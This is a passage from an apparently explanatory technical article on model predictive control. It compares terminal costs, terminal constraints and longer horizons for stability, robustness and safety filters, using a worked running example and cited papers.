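With this terminal cost and region, the closed loop was stable at a horizon of 15 steps. Without them it was unstable at 15, and the shortest stabilising horizon found by trial and error was 35. The 15-step problem took between 37 and 56 per cent as long to solve as the 35-step problem, depending on the starting state, and the two controllers performed about equally well. Krener considers this saving in computing time the more important reason to use a terminal cost, since a long enough horizon can also give stability but requires the solver to choose more actions.

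Jadbabaie and colleagues showed that a control Lyapunov function can stabilise the loop without an explicit terminal constraint. Omitting the constraint makes each planning problem considerably faster to solve. Their guarantee covers at least the starting states from which the simple controller behind F works on its own, and a longer horizon extends the guarantee to more states. They demonstrated the improvement on an inverted pendulum.

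### Less accurate terminal costs and longer horizons

For a complicated plant, even a local control Lyapunov function can be hard to find, and a terminal cost learned from data will rarely satisfy the descent condition exactly. The running example suggests that a rougher F can suffice with a longer horizon. For stability, the terminal weight must exceed 10 when N = 1, 2.9 when N = 2, and 0.5 when N = 3. When N = 4, the planner needs no terminal cost.

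*On the stability of receding horizon control with a general terminal cost* (Jadbabaie and Hauser, 2005) proves that, for a class of nonlinear systems with limits on the inputs, any terminal cost that is never negative gives exponential stability once the horizon is long enough. Exponential stability means that deviations shrink at least as fast as a geometric sequence. *On the stability of unconstrained receding horizon control* (Hauser, 2001) presented an earlier result for systems without such limits.

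Their proof uses what they call a sandwiching argument. A planner with no terminal cost underestimates V∞, one whose terminal cost lies above V∞ overestimates it, and both errors vanish as the horizon grows. In the example with N = 4, the optimal cost from x = 1 is 24.1 without a terminal cost and 31.4 with F = 100x². Every weight between 0 and 100 gives a cost between those two, and the gap closes as N increases, so the choice of weight matters less.

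To calculate how long the horizon must be, *Stability and performance analysis of NMPC* relaxes the descent condition by a tolerance ε. From each state some action must satisfy

F(f(x, v)) + ℓ(x, v) ≤ (1 + ε)F(x).

When ε = 0, this is the original condition. Otherwise, the extended plan in the proof may cost up to εF(x(N)) more than before, but the planner's optimal cost still falls if this excess is smaller than the stage cost of the step just taken. A designer can ensure this by making F more accurate, which lowers ε, or by lengthening the horizon, because a longer plan tends to end closer to the target, where F is small. The paper proves that if ε is small enough, the system is stable at every horizon, including N = 1.

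These guarantees are conservative because they must hold for every system with the same bounds on its costs. In the running example with N = 1, they cover terminal weights above about 30, although any weight above 10 works. For a weight of 10.5, the paper's simplest formula requires a horizon of 87 steps, but one step is enough.

### Finite tail costs

The relaxed condition can justify a terminal cost that needs very little design work. Suppose an engineer already has a controller that stabilises the plant near its target. The finite tail cost of a state is the total stage cost of M further steps from that state under this controller. If the plant is stable on its own, the controller can hold the input constant. Köhler and Allgöwer trace the infinite-tail version to De Nicolao and colleagues in 1998 and the finite version to Magni and colleagues in 2001.

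In the running example, the controller u = −1.5x halves the state at every step. The first stage cost is 23.5x², and each later one is a quarter of the one before. The finite tail cost is 23.5x² for M = 1, 29.4x² for M = 2 and 30.8x² for M = 3, approaching 31.33x² as M grows. All of these weights stabilise the loop with N = 1, and those with M ≥ 6 also meet the original descent condition.

Köhler and Allgöwer prove that if the simple controller makes the stage costs decay geometrically, the tolerance ε shrinks roughly geometrically as the tail gets longer. For any N, a large enough M therefore guarantees stability near the target. This is attractive because a longer tail adds steps to simulate but no actions for the solver to choose.

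A terminal cost can greatly shorten the planning horizon needed to guarantee stability. For the four water tanks, Köhler and Allgöwer plan N = 5 steps, add a tail of M = 25 steps under a linear controller, and prove that the closed loop is stable for a reasonable range of starting levels. The best earlier guarantee they cite for this plant without such a tail required at least 132 planned steps, extra weighting in the cost, and carrying out 20 planned actions before each replanning. A linear analysis of the tanks indicates that N = 1 with M = 8 also gives a stable loop, though perhaps only from levels very close to the target.

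A longer tail can't fully replace a longer plan. The simple controller is usually not optimal and may work only near the target, so a very long tail gives an accurate estimate of that controller's cost, which can be well above V∞. The designer has to increase N to bring the closed loop close to optimal performance or to guarantee stability from much further away.

A modest horizon may still be enough. The chain of six masses was unstable at N = 5 with no terminal cost. *Stability and performance analysis of NMPC* keeps that horizon, adds a ten-step tail cost and raises the penalty on the motion of all the masses. In simulation, the controller first applies full force in alternating directions, much as the infinite-horizon optimal controller does, and then quickly brings the chain to rest.

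## What does a terminal constraint add?

A terminal cost penalizes a bad final state but doesn't rule it out. Suppose that u in the running example, x+ = 2x + u, must again lie between −1 and 1, so that no controller can bring back a state beyond 1. At x = 1.2, a planner with the terminal cost 31.32x² still returns a plan, with no sign that the state can't be brought back, and a larger terminal weight would not change that.

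A terminal constraint does rule it out. If every plan must end in a suitable set T, any permitted plan proves that the system can stay within its limits after the plan ends. If T is the interval from −0.66 to 0.66, no plan of any length can reach it from 1.2, so the solver reports at once that the problem has no solution. Without a terminal constraint, the solver for the three-step planner that also had to keep x between −10 and 10 did not report this until the state had reached 4.2.

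### Why a plan exists at every later step

T has to be an invariant set of permitted states. Recursive feasibility then follows from the extended plan in the stability proof for terminal costs. That plan takes the unused actions of the old plan and adds one more action, v, that keeps the state in T. With an exact model and no disturbance, the unused actions lead through the same states as in the old plan, all of which are permitted. The extended plan is therefore permitted and again ends in T, and the same argument applies at every later step. The argument doesn't use costs, so the guarantee holds even if the solver returns the first permitted plan it finds.

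If T is not invariant, there may be no such action v. Suppose N = 1 and T is the interval from −1.5 to 1.5. From 1.2, the planner can reach 1.4, which is in T. From 1.4, the closest it can get to T is 1.8, so it has no permitted plan.

An invariant T does not ensure stability either. One example has N = 1, no terminal cost, and T running from −0.9 to 0.9, which is invariant because full force takes 0.9 to 0.8. From x = 0.3, the lowest-cost permitted action is zero, and the state doubles to 0.6. The planner then applies −0.3, just enough to keep the state in T, and the state moves to 0.9. From there it applies −0.9 at every step, so the state stays at 0.9 forever, at a cost of 8.91 per step. To bring the state to the target, the designer also needs a terminal cost that meets the descent condition, or a T so small that reaching it counts as success.

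Grüne notes that a designer doesn't need T if the whole set of permitted states is invariant, but that such a set is generally very hard to construct. A small invariant set around the target is much easier to find.

### Ending exactly at the target

The smallest possible T is the target itself. Keerthi and Gilbert proved stability for this case in 1988. T is then invariant if some permitted action holds the system at the target, as u = 0 does in the running example. No terminal cost is necessary, because the old plan ends at rest on the target and the step added at each replanning has zero stage cost. The planner's optimal cost therefore falls each time by at least the stage cost of the step just taken.

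This approach requires very little design work, but it restricts where the system can start. The largest correction is 1, so the N = 1 planner can reach zero only from states between −0.5 and 0.5. From those states it must apply u = −2x. At x = 0.5 this is the largest correction, and the total cost is 10.25. The best infinite-horizon action there is −0.76, which gives a total cost of 7.83.

Nonlinear systems also pose a numerical problem, because a solver would in general need infinitely many iterations to make the last state exactly zero. If it stops within some tolerance of zero, the proof no longer covers states within that tolerance.

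### Ending where a simple controller takes over

Michalska and Mayne (1993), in *Robust receding horizon control of constrained nonlinear systems*, replaced the terminal point with a region around the target. Outside this region, a planner steers the system toward it. Inside, a linear controller designed for the linearized system takes over. Chen and Allgöwer's later quasi-infinite-horizon scheme uses the linear controller only in the design and never applies it to the system.

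In the running example, the linear controller u = −1.52x stays within the force limits when the state is between −0.66 and 0.66. A dual-mode controller that starts at 0.9 plans two steps of full force, which take the state to 0.8 and then 0.6. The linear controller then brings it to 0.29, 0.14 and so on. The planner needs two steps at the start, one at 0.8 and none after that, so its horizon can shrink as the state approaches the range where the linear controller can take over.

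Michalska and Mayne report that the scheme needs only approximate minimisation and considerably less computation than earlier planners for constrained nonlinear systems. They also make the state and terminal sets small to leave a margin for errors in the model.

### Horizon, terminal set and admissible starts

If T runs from −c to c, the running example has a simple formula for the admissible starts. Full force doubles the distance between the state and the limit at 1, so a plan of N steps can reach T from any state up to

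1 − (1 − c)/2^N.

| Horizon N | Plan ends at 0 | Plan ends within 0.66 | Plan ends within 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.970 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.915 | 0.985 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.957 | 0.993 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.989 | 0.998 |

Each extra step halves the distance to 1. Replacing the point with the region up to 0.66 has the same effect as adding about one and a half steps, and using the region up to 0.94 has the same effect as adding about four. The largest region requires the heavier terminal cost, 100x², but at N = 2 this makes control near the target only 0.6 per cent worse than optimal.

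The constraint also rejects starts from which the system could recover. At x = 0.95, a planner with N = 2 and T ending at 0.66 has no permitted plan. Without the constraint but with the same terminal cost, 31.32x², the planner would bring the system back from every state below 1, applying full force at 0.95. The solver returns the same message at 0.95, where recovery is possible, as at 1.2, where it is not. This is one reason some control theorists would rather lengthen the horizon than impose a terminal constraint.

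For a nonlinear system, the admissible starts can form strange shapes. Allan and Rawlings (2018), in *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC*, study a system whose two state variables change by u and u³ at each step, where u is the action and neither the state nor the action is limited. If every plan must end at zero, a one-step planner can start only on the curve x₂ = x₁³. A two-step planner can start from two regions around that curve, and a three-step planner can start anywhere.

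### A constraint that the cost enforces

A terminal constraint can make the planning problem much harder to solve, particularly if it is the only constraint on the state. *On the Stability of Constrained MPC Without Terminal Constraint* (Limon, Alamo and colleagues, 2006) shows how a designer can leave the constraint out and still have every plan end in T.

Let T be the set of states where F(x) ≤ α, and let F meet the descent condition there. Suppose the optimal plan ends outside T, so that its terminal cost alone exceeds α. The plan can't have passed through T, because from any state in T the planner could finish at a further cost of at most α. Every state in the plan therefore lies outside T. If each step outside T costs more than some amount d, the whole plan costs more than Nd + α. An optimal plan that costs at most Nd + α must therefore end in T, whether or not the designer imposes the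 constraint.

Multiplying the terminal cost by a factor λ raises the threshold to Nd + λα. If a plan ends well inside T, the threshold rises faster than the plan's cost, so a large enough λ brings the cost below the threshold. Limon and colleagues prove that such a λ exists for any starting state from which some plan reaches the interior of T. The controller therefore works from almost the same starting states as one with an explicit constraint.

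In the running example with F = 31.32x², α is 13.63 and d is 0.435. From x = 0.9 with N = 2, full force costs 21.45 in stage costs and ends at 0.6, where F is 11.28. The guarantee therefore requires

21.45 + 11.28λ ≤ 0.87 + 13.63λ,

or λ of about 8.7. From 0.91 it requires about 26, and the figure grows without limit as the start approaches 0.915. These factors are far larger than necessary, since the planner already chooses full force, and so ends in T, with λ = 1. Limon and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is probably conservative. Because a heavier terminal weight also takes the controller further from optimal, they give a rule for reducing λ at each step as the system approaches the target.

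### Abrupt actions

A planner with a shorter horizon needs larger inputs to finish at an exact point. *A Unified Framework for Robust Data-Driven Model Predictive Control with Terminal Ingredients* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect on an unstable system modelled on an inverted pendulum. The controller has no model of the system. It uses 200 recorded inputs and slightly noisy outputs to make predictions and to construct its terminal cost and terminal region. The input must stay between −4 and 4.

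| Horizon | Cost, plan ends at a point | Cost, plan ends in a region | Cost, no terminal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 48.2 | 15.7 | Diverges |
| 10 | 20.2 | 14.6 | Diverges |
| 15 | 15.3 | 14.2 | 33.8 |
| 20 | 14.4 | 14.1 | 16.9 |

At horizon 6, the planner that had to end at a point drove the input to its limit of 4, while the planner that had to end within a region never went above 1.22. Shrinking the region to a tenth of its width raised the cost from 15.7 to 34.5. The point constraint brought the output to the target faster, so a designer who cares only about speed might prefer it. By horizon 20, the choice of constraint hardly mattered, because the planner had enough time to approach the point gently.

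Without terminal conditions, the controller needed a horizon of 20 to come close to the results it achieved with the terminal region and a horizon of 6, and its computations took 200 seconds in total instead of 129. These figures come from one simulated system with two state variables, so the exact ratios may not carry over to other plants.

A terminal point constraint can also make the controller's action jump between neighboring states. In Allan and Rawlings' system, the three-step plan from (3, 3) is to apply u = −1 three times. The moves add up to −3 and so do their cubes, so both variables reach zero. From (3, 2.99), no similar plan exists, and the first move must be either below −3 or above about 5.

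### When tiny disturbances break stability

The proof of recursive feasibility assumes that the system arrives exactly where the plan predicted. *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (Grimm, Messina and colleagues, 2003) shows that with limits on the state, or with a terminal constraint and a short horizon, a controller that is stable when predictions are exact may have no robustness. Arbitrarily small disturbances can keep the system away from its target even though every planning problem still has a solution. *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (Grimm, Tuna and colleagues, 2004) is the journal paper on these examples.

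This happens, for example, in a system with two state variables, a and b, and an action u between 0 and 1. At each step a becomes (1 − u)a, and b becomes u times the state's distance from zero, √(a² + b²). The planner has N = 2 and must end at zero. If a is not zero, the only plan that does this is u = 1, which makes a zero, followed by u = 0, which makes b zero. From (1, 0) the state goes to (0, 1) and then to zero.

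Suppose a disturbance adds a tiny amount ε to a after every step. The first step then leads to (ε, 1) instead of (0, 1). Since a is not zero, the only permitted plan again begins with u = 1, and the state returns to (ε, 1). The controller keeps applying the first action of a two-step plan and never reaches the second. The state stays at a distance of about 1 from the target, however small ε is.

Lengthening the horizon by one step, to N = 3, fixes the problem. With a stage cost of a² + b², the planner at (ε, 1) now chooses an action close to zero, which brings the state to within about ε of the target. From every other state, its first action reduces the distance to the target by at least 29 per cent, so small disturbances have only small effects.

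Many MPC controllers are robust. *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC* (Allan, Bates and colleagues, 2016) reports two results from Grimm and colleagues' journal paper. MPC is robust for linear systems with quadratic costs and linear inequality constraints, such as the running example. It is also robust for nonlinear systems with continuous dynamics if the control law or the value function is continuous.

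A continuous value function is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. In Allan and Rawlings' system, the value function jumps along a curve that runs all the way to the target, yet they prove that the three-step controller is robust. One move takes the system into the set of states from which it can reach the target in two steps, and the curve lies outside that set. Far from the target, the gap between the set and the curve is too wide for a small disturbance to cross. The gap is narrow near the target, but the jump is also small there.

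### Regions, soft limits and tightened limits

A terminal region with some width gives a planner room for error. In the running example, T ends at 0.66. If a disturbance d shifts the state after the first action, the error doubles at every step, so the extended old plan ends 2^N × d from where it would have ended without the disturbance. Even from the edge of T, the linear controller would have brought the state to 0.32, which is 0.34 inside the edge. With N = 3, the extended plan therefore still ends in T if d is at most 0.04. If T were the single point zero, any disturbance would make the extended plan miss it, and the planner would have to find a different plan.

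Allan and colleagues base a general proof on this margin. They assume continuous dynamics, a terminal region with an interior, and a terminal controller that moves states from the region's edge into its interior. They show that the system then settles close to its target if disturbances are small enough, even if the solver never finds the best plan.

Allan and colleagues also make the limits on the state soft, which means that the planner may violate them but each violation adds a penalty to the cost. They argue that a disturbance can always push a real system past a limit on its state, and that the controller must still respond sensibly when this happens. An exact penalty is steep enough that the planner breaks a limit only when it can't avoid doing so. Limits on the actions stay hard, and so does the terminal region.

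Softening every limit would bring back the weakness of a pure terminal cost, because the solver would return a plan from any state, even one beyond recovery. Dzhumageldyev, Airaldi and Dabiri (2025) accept a similar compromise in *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions*. Their planner learns to steer around obstacles under soft safety constraints, which keep the problem solvable during training. Penalties teach it to avoid violations, but Dzhumageldyev and colleagues state that recursive feasibility is not guaranteed. An engineer who uses soft limits can at least monitor the planned violation and treat any value above zero as an alarm.

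The planner can also use limits that are tighter than the real ones. Allan and colleagues credit a 2002 paper by Limón Marruedo, Álamo and Camacho with a method of this kind that preserves recursive feasibility. If each step in the running example can add an error of up to 0.01, the prediction can be off by as much as 0.01 after one step, 0.03 after two and 0.07 after three. The planner keeps each predicted state at least that far inside its limit. After ten steps the margin would need to be 10.2, far wider than the range in which the system can recover.

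For an unstable system, the designer can avoid this by planning a correction rule along with the actions. If the controller applies a correction of −1.5 times each deviation from the plan, the deviation halves at every step and never exceeds 0.02. The planner must then reserve 0.03 of its action range for these corrections.

### Safety filters and safe stops

A terminal set can also protect a system whose main controller offers no guarantees, such as a learned policy or a human operator. A predictive safety filter checks each action before the system carries it out:

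1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. The filter looks for a plan that begins with this action, respects all limits and ends in a safe terminal set. If it finds one, it lets the action through and stores the rest of the plan.
3. If no such plan exists, the filter applies the permitted action closest to the proposal that does have one.
4. If the solver fails or runs out of time, the filter carries out the next action of the stored plan. Once that plan has ended, a simple controller keeps the system in the terminal set.

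Suppose a faulty policy in the running example always proposes u = 0, and the filter uses N = 2 and T ending at 0.66. After the first action, the system must be able to reach T in one step, so the next state can be at most 0.83. From x = 0.5, the policy's action would lead to 1, so the filter replaces it with −0.17. At 0.83 the filter applies −0.83, which keeps the state there for as long as the policy proposes zero. The filter keeps the system recoverable, but the policy still has to bring it to the target.

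With N = 3, the filter would let the state rise to 0.915. A longer plan leaves the policy more freedom but a smaller margin for disturbances. The engineer only has to prove that the region up to 0.66 is safe, and planning extends the range of states the filter allows beyond that region.

Simpler filters check only the next step. Many use a control barrier function, which is positive in the safe set and may shrink by no more than a certain fraction per step. *Constraint Horizon in Model Predictive Control* (do Nascimento, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such filters as short-sighted and prone to sudden, aggressive evasive actions. Its planner adds up costs over many steps but enforces the safety limits on only some of them. The problem stays recursively feasible because the system starts inside an invariant set, and enforcing the limit on the first predicted state is enough to keep it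 there. The designer must know a large invariant set in advance, whereas an ordinary terminal constraint needs only a small one that the plan can reach.

For a road vehicle, the natural terminal set is being stopped in a safe place. A planner with this constraint accepts a move only if the vehicle could still brake to a stop afterwards. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, brakes at 8 metres per second squared and replans every half second. The car would cover 10 metres in another half second at this speed and 25 more while braking, so the planner needs 35 metres of clear road. If fog cuts the view to 30 metres, the planner rejects the move and carries out the braking plan it stored half a second earlier, which stops the car in 25 metres.

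The guarantee depends on the model and on the choice of terminal set. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, it needs 40 metres to stop, and the stored plan ends in a collision. A cautious designer therefore assumes weaker braking than the car is capable of, which is a form of tightened constraint. Other traffic can also hit a car that stops on a level crossing or in a motorway lane, so the terminal set has to exclude such places and the plan has to be long enough to reach a safer one.

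## Can a longer horizon replace terminal conditions?

In the running example, x+ = 2x + u, a planner without terminal conditions stabilises the system once its horizon reaches four steps. Many engineers likewise leave out the terminal cost and the terminal constraint and lengthen the horizon until the closed loop behaves well. Worthmann writes in *Estimates on the Prediction Horizon Length in Model Predictive Control* that designers seldom use terminal conditions in practice.

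Tuning the horizon by trial shows only that the tested starting states were safe. Control theorists have therefore looked for ways to calculate a horizon guaranteed to be long enough. Such a horizon often exists, but it tends to be far longer than the system needs, and no such horizon exists for one common kind of robot with the usual cost function.

### Growth constants

Let ℓ*(x) be the cheapest stage cost available at state x, whatever the action. In the example this is x², the cost of doing nothing for one step. Let V_K(x) be the lowest cost of K steps from x, with no terminal cost. The growth constant γ_K is a number for which

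V_K(x) ≤ γ_K ℓ*(x) for every permitted state x.

With no limit on u, the smallest growth constants in the example are the values of P that produced the horizon table: 1, 4.64, 13.67, 24.10, 29.27 and so on, approaching 31.32. The total cost of bringing the system back to its target is therefore 31.32 times the cost of one step at the present deviation.

The theory requires the growth constants to stay below some fixed number however large K becomes. Coron, Grüne and Worthmann (2019) call this property cost controllability in *Model Predictive Control, Cost Controllability, and Homogeneity*. It holds, for instance, if some controller makes the stage costs decay geometrically. The stage cost must also be positive everywhere except at the target, which rules out many economic objectives.

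### A smaller descent at each step

With a suitable terminal cost, the planner's optimal cost V_N falls at every step by at least the full stage cost. Without one, the theory settles for a fraction α of it, where α is greater than 0 and at most 1:

V_N(next state) ≤ V_N(x) − α ℓ(x, u(0)).

Any positive α is enough to make V_N a Lyapunov function. Adding up the inequality along the closed loop, as before, shows that α times the total stage cost is at most V_N at the starting state. Without a terminal cost, V_N is also at most V∞. Therefore

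closed-loop cost from x ≤ V_N(x)/α ≤ V∞(x)/α.

If α is 0.5, the controller costs at most twice the optimum.

An engineer can calculate α for a single step from two consecutive plans. At N = 4 and x = 1, V_N falls from 24.10 to 17.21 and the stage cost is 14.34, so α is 6.90/14.34, or 0.48. In this example α is the same at every state, so the closed-loop cost is exactly V_N/α, which is about 50.1. That is 60 per cent above the optimum of 31.3, compared with 2 per cent at N = 5.

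For most systems nobody can check every state like this, which is why theorists estimate α from the growth constants.

### From growth constants to a horizon

By Bellman's principle, when i steps of an optimal plan remain, their total cost is at most γ_i times the stage cost of the next step. That step therefore accounts for at least 1/γ_i of the remaining cost, leaving at most the fraction (γ_i − 1)/γ_i. Multiplying these fractions along the plan shows that the last stage cost is tiny if the plan is long, so a long optimal plan ends close to the target even without terminal conditions.

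Now the controller takes one step and plans again. It could follow the old plan as far as x(N−1), the last state that carried a cost, and then take the best two steps from there. Those two steps cost at most γ_2 times the old last stage cost, so the new plan costs at most γ_2 − 1 times that small amount more than the remainder of the old one. Working this through gives

α = 1 − (γ_2 − 1)(γ_N − 1) × the product of (γ_i − 1)/γ_i for i = 2, …, N−1.

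Worthmann attributes this estimate to Tuna, Messina and Teel. In the running example, it becomes positive at N = 139.

The planner could also leave the old plan earlier, and the growth constants limit the cost of each such alternative. Grüne (2007), in *Analysis and design of unconstrained nonlinear MPC schemes*, takes all of them into account with a small linear program. It searches for the sequence of stage costs that satisfies every bound and makes α as low as possible. Grüne, Pannek and colleagues (2010), in *Analysis of unconstrained nonlinear MPC schemes with time varying control horizon*, solved the program by hand. Write A for the product of γ_2, …, γ_N and B for the product of γ_2 − 1, …, γ_N − 1. Then

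α = 1 − (γ_N − 1) B/(A − B).

As N grows, B becomes negligible compared with A, so α approaches 1. If the growth constants are bounded, a long enough horizon therefore makes the closed loop stable and brings its performance as close to optimal as the designer likes.

In the running example, the formula gives α = −52 at N = 4, where the true value is 0.48. The formula's α first becomes positive at N = 99, but it is only 0.003 there, so the performance bound would allow a cost more than 300 times the optimum. Guaranteeing a cost of at most twice the optimum requires a horizon of 120 steps.

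A simpler version needs only one number γ that is at least as large as all the growth constants. It guarantees stability if

N > 2 + ln(γ − 1)/(ln γ − ln(γ − 1)),

which is close to γ ln γ when γ is large. For the example it gives 108.

### Why the guaranteed horizons are so long

The formula uses only the system's growth constants, so it has to cover the worst system that shares them. Grüne proves that no better formula is possible from these constants alone. Whenever α is negative, there is a system that satisfies the same bounds but that the planner fails to stabilise.

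The constructed system has a row of states. The lowest-cost N-step plan from one state in the middle is to keep moving right, but from the next state to the right, it is to keep moving left. The controller therefore takes one step right, replans, takes one step left, and repeats this forever. An action that leads to the target is always available, but over N steps it has a higher cost than moving along the row.

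The system x+ = 2x + u has no such trap, and the 95 surplus steps come from not using that fact. Grüne's example of the opposite extreme is a stable system that the controller can't affect, so every horizon "stabilises" it.

For most nonlinear plants the growth constants are estimates, which adds more slack. An engineer typically finds a workable sequence of actions from each state and adds up its costs. Worthmann does this for an electrical generator with three state variables, on a grid of 3,091 states. Taking the worst state separately for each step and then adding the results gives a guaranteed horizon of 41. Adding up the costs for each state first and then taking the worst total gives 32. The older estimate gives 51.

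### Choosing a stage cost that shortens the horizon

Growth constants depend on the stage cost, which the designer is free to choose when the aim is to hold a target. In the running example, the stage cost is x² plus a weight times u², and changing that weight greatly affects the guarantee.

| Weight on effort | Limit of the growth constants | Horizon guaranteed by the formula | Shortest stabilising horizon |
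|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.37 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.24 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 31.3 | 99 | 4 |
| 100 | 301 | about 1,630 | 6 |

When the weight on control effort is small, correcting a deviation adds little more to the objective than tolerating it for one step, and the formula is nearly exact. As the weight increases, the guaranteed horizon grows much faster than the true one. The drawback of a lower weight is that the controller uses more effort.

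Grüne finds that an early jump in cost increases the guaranteed horizon more than slow progress afterwards does. Suppose a system's stage cost can rise to 3 times its lowest possible initial value and then halves at every step. The guaranteed horizon is 11. If the cost can rise to only 1.2 times that value but then falls by only 20 per cent per step, the total is the same but the guaranteed horizon is 4.

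Grüne also tests the approach on a linear system with two state variables. Earlier work had found that the shortest stabilising horizon for this system is 5, while the approach first gives an estimate of 12. Halving the weight on the action reduces the estimate to 5, and multiplying the last stage cost in the plan by 4 reduces it to 4. This extra weight must be chosen carefully, because in another of Grüne's cases a weight of 25 lengthened the guaranteed horizon from 7 to 9.

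The designer can also let the controller carry out several planned actions before it replans. If it carries out about half of each plan, the horizon needed for the guarantee is roughly 1.4γ instead of γ ln γ. In the running example, the horizon is 43 steps, and the controller carries out 21 of them without measuring the state again. But an error of 0.01 in the measured state would grow to about 21,000 over those 21 steps, so the guarantee is useless for any real system with these dynamics. Grüne warns that replanning less often makes a controller less able to respond to disturbances.

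### Goods on a network

Some kinds of system have good growth constants because of how the problem is structured. *Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs* (Schurig, Ohlin and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which goods at storage points have to reach a destination. Each storage point and connection has a limited capacity, and the cost is proportional to the amounts stored and moved. The systems are called "positive" because quantities can't be negative. Leaving everything where it is breaks no limit, so the planner always has a permitted plan.

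Schurig and colleagues use a simple controller to bound the growth constants. At every step, each storage point sends a fixed fraction of its contents along the route that would be best without capacity limits. The total cost of this controller is a weighted sum of the amounts stored, and comparing the weights with the storage costs gives γ. They then use an optimiser to find the fractions that minimise γ.

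In an example with five storage points, γ is 6.4 and the guaranteed horizon is 12. With N = 16, the cost is guaranteed to be at most 1.85 times the optimum. Starting from a full network, the planner with N = 16 also used detours around a bottleneck, which reduced its cost to 56.5, compared with 112.0 for the simple controller. Schurig and colleagues caution that other storage costs could make the guaranteed horizon much longer.

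### A robot for which no horizon is long enough

Müller and Worthmann (2017), in *Quadratic costs do not always work in MPC*, showed that a longer horizon can't always replace terminal conditions. Their counterexample is a simple robot with two driven wheels, which can drive forwards and backwards and turn but can't slide sideways. The robot can still reach any position and heading in a finite time. But with a quadratic stage cost and no terminal conditions, the planner does not reliably bring it to its target, no matter how long the horizon is.

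Suppose the robot faces the right way but stands 1 centimetre to the side of its target. It can turn by a small angle a, drive forwards a distance d, turn back and reverse. This shifts it sideways by about a × d, so a = 0.1 radians and d = 0.1 metres would be enough. Leaving out constant factors, the manoeuvre has a quadratic cost of a² + d² = 0.02, while standing still has a cost of 0.01² = 0.0001 per step. The manoeuvre lowers the total cost only if the horizon is longer than about 200 steps.

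The robot needs a longer horizon the closer it is to the target. At a tenth of a millimetre, a and d are both 0.01 and the manoeuvre costs 0.0002, but standing still costs only 0.00000001 per step, so the horizon would have to be about 20,000 steps. However long the horizon is, standing still is the lowest-cost plan from some positions close to the target. The robot then stays where it is, and the next plan is the same. By this rough arithmetic, a robot with a 200-step horizon could stop about a centimetre to the side of the target. That may be good enough for some jobs, but not for coupling to a charging station.

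*Model Predictive Control of Non-Holonomic Vehicles* (Rosenfelder, Ebel and colleagues, 2022) extends the proof to a car and to robots with one or two trailers. Non-holonomic vehicles have wheels that restrict the direction in which they can move at any moment. The paper points out that engineers almost always use quadratic costs and expect a longer horizon to fix any stability problem.

The growth constants show the same failure. Near the target, the best K-step plan is to stand still, which costs K times as much as standing still for one step, so γ_K = K and the constants have no upper limit. Substituting γ_K = K into the formula gives α = 0 for every N. This is consistent with a robot that never moves, since its V_N stays constant.

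A different stage cost fixes the problem. Coron and colleagues choose a separate exponent for each term, according to how hard it is to move the system in that direction. For a simplified version of the robot, they square the sideways deviation and raise the forward deviation, the heading and both actions to the fourth power. The manoeuvre from 1 centimetre then has a cost of a⁴ + d⁴ = 0.0002, the same as standing still for two steps. From a tenth of a millimetre, the manoeuvre's cost again equals that of standing still for two steps. The growth constants are now bounded, and a long enough horizon brings the system to its target. Worthmann, Mehrez and colleagues had already proved stability for the wheeled robot with a tailored, non-quadratic cost in *Model Predictive Control of Nonholonomic Mobile Robots without Stabilizing Constraints and Costs*. Rosenfelder and colleagues gave a design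 procedure for other vehicles and tested it on a real robot with a trailer.

The usual way to design a terminal cost doesn't help here because it starts from a linear model of the robot at its target, and in that model the robot can't move sideways. Requiring every plan to end exactly at the target would work in principle, since standing still would no longer be a permitted plan. *MPC-based motion planning for non-holonomic systems* (2025) notes that applied publications rely mostly on experiments and have paid little attention to proving that the vehicle always arrives.

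### Limits on the state without a terminal set

Worthmann's version of the theory assumes that from every permitted state some action leads to another permitted state. Real limits often violate this assumption, and a planner without a terminal set can then reach a state from which no plan is permitted.

Boccia and colleagues prove that a long horizon can prevent this for starting states from which the total future cost is at most some number C. Their proof uses a neighborhood of the target in which the system can stay. Let M be the lowest stage cost outside this neighborhood. If the horizon is long enough, the last stage cost of the optimal plan is below M, so the plan must reach the neighborhood, and from there it can continue without violating the constraints. The neighborhood acts as a terminal set, although the designer never imposes it on the planner.

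The required horizon grows roughly in proportion to (C/M) ln C. In the running example, with u between −1 and 1 and the neighborhood from −0.66 to 0.66, C is 32.7 for starts up to 0.9 and M is 0.435. The guarantee requires a horizon of 324 steps, although a planner with N = 4 recovers from 0.9.

For linear systems with convex limits, Boccia and colleagues prove a more general result about the set of states from which the system can respect its limits forever. For any closed region strictly inside this set, some horizon makes the planner work from every state in the region. There may be no single horizon that works for the whole set, because the cost of recovery can grow without bound near the set's edge. Staying near the edge may then have a lower cost than returning to the target.

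This guarantee is harder to use than a terminal constraint, because the solver no longer tests each starting state. The engineer has to know beforehand that the state is in the safe region.

### Using terminal conditions to calculate a horizon

*A missing link between nonlinear MPC schemes with guaranteed stability* (Schulze Darup and Cannon, 2015) shows that an engineer can use a terminal cost F to calculate the horizon for a planner that leaves F out. If F meets the descent condition, it is never below V∞. If F(x) is also at most γ times ℓ*(x), then γ bounds every growth constant, and the engineer can calculate the horizon from γ.

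In the running example without limits, F = 31.32x² makes γ = 31.32, so the simpler formula gives the horizon of 108. The less accurate F = 100x² gives a horizon of 460.

Schulze Darup and Cannon compared planning with and without terminal conditions on a discrete-time version of the unstable system that Chen and Allgöwer had used. With a terminal cost and terminal set, a horizon of 50 steps covered a large range of starting states. Without them, the planner needed 1,154 steps to guarantee a comparable range, and 171 to guarantee a much smaller one. They say such horizons may be too long for practical use. They also stress that the true range of safe starting states may be large at much shorter horizons, although there is generally no systematic way to compute it.

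The comparison also shows a drawback of terminal conditions. With N = 20, the terminal cost made the planner considerably overestimate the future cost during its first steps from one starting state, though the system's path looked the same as with the longer horizons.

### The dispute over terminal conditions

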